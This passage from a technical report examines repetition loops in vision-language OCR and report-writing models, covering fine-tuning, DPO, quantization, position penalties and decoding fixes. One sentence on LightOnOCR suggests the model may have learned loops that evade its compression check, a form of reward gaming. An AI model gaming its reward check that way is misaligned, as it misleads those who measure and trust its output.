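|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12 (0.839) | 10 (0.845) | 8 (0.904) | 5 (0.906) |
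| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3 (0.549) | 20 (0.786) | 16 (0.819) | 7 (0.793) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 168 (0.214) | 258 (0.354) | 80 (0.640) | 20 (0.654) |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 7 (0.823) | 3 (0.926) | 5 (0.928) | 2 (0.927) |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 13 (0.791) | 5 (0.810) | 8 (0.917) | 1 (0.921) |

One page is 0.20% of the benchmark, so some results that look impressive depend on very few pages. Supervised training of all the weights cut the loop rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 2.42% to 1.61%, a difference of only four pages. The paper also gives two figures for olmOCR-2 after DPO, 0.40% and 0.60%, or two and three pages.

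A rough test can show which differences are larger than chance. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their own square root, so a difference between $a$ and $b$ loops is hard to put down to chance only if

$$|a-b| > 2\sqrt{a+b}$$

By this test, the four-page improvement in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is far too small to trust, and even its full drop from 12 loops to 5 could be chance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rise from 3 loops to 16 (0.60% to 3.23%) passes, as do all of Gemma's changes. Nanonets-OCR2's drop from 8 loops to 1 only just passes.

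After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B transcribed much better but looped more often. The untuned model may have left out a lot of text, which would have given it fewer chances to loop. DPO then reduced the loop count to 7 but also lowered quality somewhat.

Gemma looped on 34% of pages before training. LoRA raised this to 52%, while training all the weights lowered it to 16% and DPO lowered it further to 4%. The fine-tuning method can therefore determine whether loops become more or less common, although LoRA did no worse than full training with the olmOCR-2 and Nanonets-OCR2 models.

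Leaving out Gemma, which would dominate any total, the other four models produced 35 loops before training, 37 after supervised training of all the weights and 15 after DPO. Supervised training greatly improved transcription but didn't reduce loops overall. The fall after DPO is too large to be chance, and every model's count fell.

It is less certain that the rejected loops caused the improvement. Most of the models rarely looped, so many of the 49,170 pairs must have contrasted two ordinary transcriptions of different quality. The researchers didn't train a version with the loops removed from the pairs, or one with extra supervised training instead of DPO. They also say they chose the final DPO settings partly by "benchmark performance". If they mean the same 496 pages, the results after DPO may be slightly too good.

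The paper also argues that it is better to start from a model that already specialises in transcription, but its evidence on loops is limited. For the larger models, the evidence is only that olmOCR-2 looped on 2 or 3 pages and Qwen2.5-VL-7B looped on 5.

### Compression can bring the loops back

Developers often compress a finished model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. The tuned Nanonets-OCR2 still looped on only one page with an 8-bit floating-point format. With 4-bit weights, it looped on 55 pages (11.09%), and its quality score fell from 0.921 to 0.831. The researchers had left the vision encoder uncompressed, so the extra loops and lower score came from compressing the language side of the model. The larger olmOCR-2 had only 8 loops at 4 bits.

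A loop rate measured before compression therefore says little about the version a hospital or archive might actually run.

### Loop rates in other transcription systems

Dharma-AI's paper reports no loop rates for commercial models, only quality scores, which were 0.833 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.820 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its results therefore don't support its claim that Dharma-AI's models loop less than commercial systems.

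In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition*, Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan (2026) tested four models, none of them fine-tuned, on 2,465 images of single handwritten lines. Qwen2.5-VL-7B looped on 1.66% of the images and Qwen3-VL-8B on 0.81%. They report no loops for the two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5. This is encouraging, but transcriptions of single lines are short, which leaves little opportunity for loops, and they ran the Qwen models in 4-bit form.

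On the Brazilian pages, by contrast, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B looped more often than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (5.65% against 2.42%), so loop rates measured on one kind of document may not apply to another.

General training in transcription doesn't guarantee few loops either. DeepSeek-OCR, a model built for reading documents, looped on 22% of the Brazilian pages, though its quality score of 0.196 was so low that the test setup may not have suited it. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026) reports much lower rates for the same model in the developer's own use, at 6.25% on images from users and 3.69% on PDFs. The successor model lowered these to 4.17% and 2.88%. Its training data was nearly the same, so most of the improvement probably came from its new encoder, which rearranges the visual information into a reading order before the language model receives it.

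Reinforcement training can also penalise loops directly. Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026) did this in *LightOnOCR* with a one-billion-parameter transcription model. Repetitive text compresses very well, so they lowered the reward for outputs that compressed too far. They also rewarded outputs that ended properly. On a benchmark of 1,403 pages, the share of looping outputs fell from 1.14% to 0.50%. Both the penalty and the final count used a compression check, so part of the fall may reflect the model learning to produce loops that the check misses.

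Another AI model had generated most of the transcriptions in the same team's supervised data, so the team removed those that contained loops before training. It also added blank pages with empty transcriptions, because a model trained without blank pages may generate text when given one.

### Keeping track of the place on the page

A model transcribing a page can loop because it loses its place. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *LOCR* by extending Nougat, the model for research papers described earlier. They trained the extended model on 125,000 pages marked with the position of every word and symbol. At each step, it predicts the next token and where on the page the token after that will be.

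During transcription, the software makes the model less likely to return to places it has already read. It divides the page into a grid and adjusts each cell's score $h$ to

$$h + n \log \sigma$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens already read in that cell and $\sigma$ is now a fixed number between 0 and 1. With $\sigma = 0.85$, ten tokens in a cell reduce its odds to about a fifth. Setting $\sigma$ to 1 turns the penalty off.

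Sun and colleagues tested the model on papers from its training source and on 1,000 papers each from quantum physics and marketing, which they treated as outside its domain. The table shows the percentage of pages on which the model's output looped.

| Model | Papers from the training source | Quantum physics | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nougat (larger version) | 4.4 | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| LOCR, penalty off | 7.5 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
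| LOCR, $\sigma = 0.85$ | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Nougat got stuck in repetition loops two to three times as often on papers outside its domain, even though physics and marketing papers differ only mildly from its training data. In the quantum physics papers, it looped on 13.2% of pages, and more than half of the papers contained at least one loop.

The extra training on its own made the results worse, so the whole improvement came from the penalty. The penalty still depends on the training, because the software has nothing to adjust if the model can't predict positions. The method suits transcription better than description, because a transcriber should read each place once, while a radiologist may have reason to look at the same part of a lung twice.

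### Medical reports and satellite images

There seem to be no published loop rates from before and after fine-tuning for X-ray reports or satellite descriptions. The results for documents probably carry over in part, since supervised training works the same way in every domain. But reports are much shorter than a dense page, and loops in them may be rare even before fine-tuning. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* suggests this, because the repetition feature it describes is rarely active.

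In medicine, fine-tuned models may be more prone to repeating the same report for different patients. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) examined models that write reports on three-dimensional CT scans. One fed features from a frozen scan encoder into a Qwen2.5-VL model fine-tuned to write reports. More than a quarter of its reports were copies of a single template. Another model, CLarGen, repeated itself less, and its most common report made up only 1.8% of the total.

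Some of these copies may be correct, since many scans are healthy. DPO pairs that reject loops wouldn't discourage the others.

### Stopping loops while the model runs

Loops cost money even when software later discards the output. The Dharma-AI researchers ran an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of documents and estimated that the work would have taken 10%, 4% and 42% less time if each looping request had lasted as long as an average one. On the third set, the machine finished all the normal pages and then spent nearly three more minutes on loops.

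A repetition penalty is the easiest countermeasure to apply, but a strong one has side effects. Yaqoob and colleagues first tried a penalty of 1.3 together with a ban on repeating any three-token sequence. The models began inventing commentary, so the final test used a mild penalty of 1.05, and some loops remained.

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a text-only system that explains banking software. Loops delayed most of its runs, even though its model was already LoRA-tuned. The effect of penalising tokens that had already appeared depended on the task. The penalty reduced loops from 9 of 30 cases to none in one task, but it didn't work for listing the functions a program calls or for writing diagram code. It may fail on diagram code because that code often has to repeat the same closing word many times.

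Wang and colleagues used DPO with rejected answers that they made by repeating a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The reported loop rates fell to between 0% and 2% on all three tasks, though the exact numbers are doubtful, since 2% of the 25 test cases in one task would be half a case. Training took 15 to 18 GPU hours per task, and the researchers expect to need more training whenever a new kind of loop appears.

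They also tried beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once. With five candidates and a setting that stopped the search once five texts were complete, none of 20 runs looped. Without that setting, 6 of 10 did. Beam search requires no training, but the model remains just as prone to loops under ordinary decoding.

Another option is to retry failed pages at a higher temperature. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *olmOCR 2*, start each page at a low temperature of 0.1, which gives the best transcriptions but more loops. If the model doesn't produce an end marker, the software retries at 0.2, then 0.3, and so on up to 0.8. Their first model had used 0.8 throughout, and switching it to this method raised its overall benchmark score from 68.2 to 72.8.

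Retries work well on pages that loop only some of the time. If a page has a 60% chance of looping on each attempt, all eight attempts will loop less than 2% of the time. At 95%, all eight will loop about two thirds of the time. The later attempts also run at higher temperatures, where the model is more likely to write a wrong word.

Poznanski and colleagues used a simpler method to reduce retries. They switched the output from JSON to YAML, a plainer format that doesn't require the model to close every quotation mark and bracket. Retries fell dramatically and quality stayed the same. They also rewarded the model for ending its output, but they don't report a separate loop rate, so the effect of that reward is unknown.

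Software can also detect repeated phrases as the model writes and stop it early. If a loop starts at token 600 and the software stops the model at token 700, it avoids generating more than 90% of the tokens that a limit of 8,192 would allow. The rest of the page is still missing, so a retry, another model or a person has to finish it.
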